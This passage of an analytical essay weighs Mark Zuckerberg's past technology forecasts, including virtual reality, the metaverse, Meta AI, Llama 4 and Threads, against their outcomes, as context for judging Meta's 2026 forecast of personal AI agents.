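Zuckerberg sees this kind of cooperation as a reason to grow quickly. He told investors in October that billions of Muses "in a network at scale" would get more done by working together, and that Meta wanted to build that network as soon as possible. An agent looking for an evening when six friends are free would indeed benefit if all six had agents too. But if the protocol is truly open, the friends' agents could come from OpenAI, Google or Alibaba, and Muse would gain little from being the largest. Meta would keep the advantage only if Muses worked better with one another than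 with other companies' agents, and its competitors would then have good reason to stop using the protocol.

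## How Zuckerberg's earlier forecasts turned out

The Next Web wrote in its report on the July forecast that Zuckerberg has a habit of announcing the next big platform early, with results "from dominant to disappointing". Admirers tend to remember the platforms that became dominant, while critics remember the metaverse. Both often treat his goals as forecasts, although wanting a billion users is different from expecting them. They also tend to confuse his forecasts that a technology will spread with his forecasts that Meta will lead it. He has done better at predicting which technologies will spread.

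### Virtual reality and the metaverse

In October 2017, at Facebook's conference for virtual reality developers, Zuckerberg said, "We want to get a billion people in virtual reality," which he called a goal. UploadVR's *OC4* and Vanian's *Facebook Introduces Another Oculus Virtual Reality Headset* (2017) both noted that he set no time limit, and *OC4* added that he did not say whether the billion people would need headsets of their own. At the time, at least five million people owned Samsung's Gear VR, and Sony had sold a million PlayStation headsets. Virtual reality is still nowhere near a billion users, but without a deadline the goal can't be counted as missed.

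Platformer's *Mark in the metaverse* quotes Zuckerberg as saying in July 2021 that "over the next five years or so" people would stop seeing Facebook as mainly a social media company and see it as "a metaverse company", by which he meant one building an internet that people would feel they were inside. In the full interview, he said he hoped this would happen if the company did the work well, but Platformer's excerpt leaves out that condition.

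Those five years ended in July 2026, the month of the agent forecast, and he was wrong. Meta still earned almost all its revenue from advertising on social media, and it had put its main virtual reality app, Horizon Worlds, into maintenance mode. Of all his earlier statements, this prediction most resembles the agent forecast. It also covered five years, its date was similarly loose, and he made it before Meta had much of a product.

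The better-known metaverse statement came that October. In Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021*, which announced the company's new name, Zuckerberg wrote of a "hope" that "within the next decade, the metaverse will reach a billion people". He told investors the same month that this was a "goal". Blockworks' *Facebook CEO* quoted the word but listed the statement as a prediction in its key points.

Zuckerberg's hope that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade has not failed yet, because the decade ends in October 2031, three months after the date for agents. The outcome largely depends on who counts as a user. Zuckerberg included phones and computers as ways into the metaverse, and he wrote that no single company would create it. If playing Roblox or Fortnite on a phone is enough, hundreds of millions of people are already there. If users must feel present with somebody else,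 which he called the metaverse's defining quality, a billion by 2031 is very unlikely. The agent forecast has a similar weakness, since its outcome depends on what counts as having a personal agent.

By April 2023, investors suspected that Zuckerberg had lost interest in the metaverse. According to Fortune (2023), he told them this was "not accurate" and that Meta would keep focusing on both AI and the metaverse. Less than three years later, Meta cut hundreds of jobs from Reality Labs.

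### What Reality Labs has cost

Reality Labs lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $431 million, so it spent almost $12 for every dollar it took in. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put its total losses since the fourth quarter of 2020 at about $88 billion. The division lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reported that Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. At that rate, the total will pass $100 billion in the first half of 2027.

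The $88 billion overstates the cost of the metaverse because it also covers Reality Labs' work on AI glasses. Zuckerberg was too pessimistic about the glasses, which is unusual for him, and they have sold much better than he once expected. He told investors in January 2025 that he used to think glasses would not take off until they had full holographic displays.

After Meta's third-quarter results in 2025, Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* described Reality Labs as a "scarring" misallocation of capital that was making investors doubt the spending on AI too, though Morningstar's analysts were less worried. The AI spending is far larger. At the second quarter's rate, Meta's capital expenditure reaches $88 billion in less than nine months, while Reality Labs took nearly six years to lose that much.

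Data centers are a safer investment than headsets in one respect, because Meta can use them for advertising if agents disappoint. There was also more initial demand for AI, since hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots when Meta started building a personal agent, while few people had asked for an office in virtual reality.

Meta has also recovered from a cash squeeze before. Axios' *Meta's free cash flow sinks* reported that the $784 million announced in July was the lowest quarterly figure since the third quarter of 2022, when Reality Labs was the focus and free cash flow was only $173 million. Meta then cut jobs and costs, and by the last quarter of 2024 free cash flow was $13.2 billion. Zuckerberg was willing to cut spending under pressure, even though no shareholder could force him to. That would be harder now because so many data centers are half built.

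### The forecasts of January 2025

Zuckerberg made his most testable forecasts on 29 January 2025. According to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he expected 2025 to be the year when "a highly intelligent and personalized AI assistant reaches more ...". Meta AI had 700 million monthly users at the time and passed a billion by October. He was right about the number of users, though "highly intelligent" is a generous description of Meta AI.

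He said the assistant was popular because people found it "kind of easy to discover" in Meta's apps. This is good evidence that Meta can put an agent in front of a billion people, but not that they would trust it.

Zuckerberg also expected Meta AI to be the leading assistant. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's AI tool is on pace* (Ortutay, 2024) reported in July 2024 that he thought it was on the way to becoming the most used in the world. The following January he said it already was, and added that a service of that size "usually develops a durable long-term advantage". It's hard to tell whether Meta AI led at the end of 2025, because Meta counted monthly users and OpenAI counted weekly ones. ChatGPT now has more users in a week than Meta AI had in a month when Meta last published a total, so any advantage Meta AI had probably didn't last.

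On the same call he forecast that in 2025 it would become possible to build an AI agent with the coding ability of "around a good mid-level engineer". Fortune (2025) reported that earlier that month he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and the other companies working on it would probably have such an AI in 2025. He was more careful with investors, and when Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked about the year ahead, he said he did not expect AI engineers to be "extremely widely deployed" in 2025 and that the dramatic change would come in 2026 and after.

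Nobody has an agreed test for a mid-level engineer, but I would be surprised if a fair judge marked this one badly wrong.

Paul and Rozen reported in *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* that early in 2026 Meta's executives were "super optimistic" about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The forecast was therefore roughly right about the technology but less accurate about Meta, whose executives were excited by a competitor's product. Zuckerberg had said that whoever built such an agent first would gain "a meaningful advantage".

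His forecast for Llama 4, the open model Meta was then training, turned out worse. He wanted it "to lead" and thought 2025 might well be the year when open-source models became the most advanced and widely used, but neither happened. He put Alexandr Wang in charge of a reorganized AI division and offered researchers nine-figure sums to join. The division's Muse Spark model still did not match the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*.

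Threads is doing better. Zuckerberg expected it to reach a billion people "over the next several years", and it has grown from 320 million monthly users to more than 500 million in about 18 months. If it keeps adding 10 million a month, it will reach a billion in the second half of 2030.

### How many agents there would be

Zuckerberg has talked about agents for billions of people since at least April 2023, when he told investors he saw "an opportunity to introduce A.I. agents to billions of people". He was describing an opportunity, so the statement is hard to prove wrong. He went further in a July 2024 interview with Rowan Cheung, who runs an AI newsletter. He expected "hundreds of millions or billions" of agents eventually, and "probably more AI agents than there are people in the world" (Cheung, 2024, *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*). He also said every business would have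 one, just as it has an email address.

He gave no date for any of this. He also predicted the number of agents rather than the number of people who have them, and one company could run a million agents. The 2026 forecast is an improvement because it is about the number of people and includes at least an example of a date.

### Bets that paid off

Facebook's move to mobile advertising is the strongest evidence that Zuckerberg can manage a large change. When the company went public in 2012, it warned investors that it earned no meaningful revenue from its mobile products. By the end of 2013, those products brought in more than half of its advertising revenue. Meta also built a large business from Reels, the short videos it introduced in 2020 to compete with TikTok. By January 2025, people were resharing them more than 4.5 billion times a day, and that October Zuckerberg put their annual revenue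 at over $50 billion.

In both cases Meta was late, copied something people already liked, and put it in apps they already used. Virtual reality did not fit this pattern at all, but Muse fits it fairly well, since other companies had built agents first and people can message it in WhatsApp.

Business messaging has been a slower success. Meta told investors in its *FB Q4 2021 Prepared Remarks* that business messaging could become "an important business for us in the years to come". Quarterly revenue in the category that includes paid business messages nearly doubled between late 2024 and mid-2026, to $1 billion, but that is still less than 2% of Meta's total revenue.

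Zuckerberg's bet on data centers also looks good so far. In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model, analysts asked whether Meta still needed to spend so much. He said it was too early to know, but he would bet that building infrastructure would be "a major advantage". Eighteen months later, other companies were offering to rent Meta's compute for more than Meta had paid for it.

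He had planned to fund the construction partly by using AI to increase revenue growth. Growth rose from 21% in the last quarter of 2024 to 28% in the second quarter of 2026, but that wasn't enough because spending rose much faster.

### The admission of 2 July 2026

Twenty-seven days before the agent forecast, Zuckerberg told employees at an internal meeting that the "trajectory of the agentic development" over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Paul and Rozen of Reuters heard a recording. When Meta cut jobs in May, it also moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams, partly to benefit from AI-assisted work. Zuckerberg said those bets "haven't come to fruition yet".

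The Next Web took this to be about Meta's own agents. According to The Decoder, Wang replied on X that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry. Wang's reading reflects less badly on Meta but casts more doubt on the forecast, which depends on agents improving, whichever company makes them.

Four slow months are weak evidence about the next five years, and progress may still be steady even if it doesn't accelerate. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) CEO Zuckerberg says in internal town hall* reported that Zuckerberg still believed in the long-term trend. The size of his misjudgment is more worrying, because in January and February his senior staff feared that Meta would adapt too slowly, and by July he thought it had moved too early. If he can be that wrong about half a year, his five-year forecast needs a wide margin of error.

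He also told employees to expect more significant benefits from AI within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. In October, Meta quoted him calling the launches of Muse and Muse Wonder "major milestones" and saying that "our investments are paying off". This was his own assessment, but Muse had come out on schedule.

### How far to trust the record

| Statement | Kind | Subject | Due | Result by December 2026 |
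|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people in virtual reality (2017) | Goal | Spread | No date | Far off |
| People see Facebook as a metaverse company (2021) | Forecast, with a condition | Meta | About July 2026 | Wrong |
| The metaverse reaches a billion people (2021) | Hope | Spread | October 2031 | Very unlikely on a strict definition |
| More agents than people (2024) | Forecast | Spread | No date | Not testable |
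| An assistant reaches a billion people (2025) | Forecast | Spread | End of 2025 | Right |
| Meta AI is the leading assistant (2025) | Forecast | Meta | End of 2025 | Unclear |
| AI can match a mid-level engineer (2025) | Forecast | Capability | End of 2025 | Roughly right |
| Llama 4 leads (2025) | Goal | Meta | 2025 | Missed |
| Threads reaches a billion people (2025) | Forecast | Meta | "Several years" | On course |

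Zuckerberg was more or less right on the only two forecasts in the table that concern AI in general and whose deadlines have passed. A forecaster who is right half the time would get both right one time in four. Zuckerberg made both on the same call, for less than a year ahead, when Meta AI was already 70% of the way to a billion users. The only five-year forecast whose deadline has passed was wrong.

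The selection of these forecasts is also a problem, because they are the ones journalists and investors remembered, usually for being bold or for failing badly. A fair score would need every forecast from more than 20 years of interviews and earnings calls, with a probability for each, and Zuckerberg rarely gives probabilities. Adding or removing two or three cases could make his record look very good or very bad.

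He also has good reasons to sound confident to investors. A higher share price makes it cheaper for Meta to pay employees in shares, and lenders prefer a borrower with a convincing plan. Newsquawk reported that he told employees the share price would be higher without the AI spending, so he knew investors needed persuading.

An optimistic forecast also carries little legal risk. US law protects companies that attach adequate warnings to their forecasts, and Meta calls such statements "only predictions" when it reports its results. A mistaken forecast about 2031 will probably lead only to critical press coverage, whereas a false statement about last quarter's revenue could lead to a fraud case.

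Zuckerberg seems sincere about this forecast. He is spending more than $30 billion a quarter, and as Meta's largest individual shareholder he will lose a fortune if he is wrong. But he was also sincere about the metaverse, and kept paying for it through years of losses.
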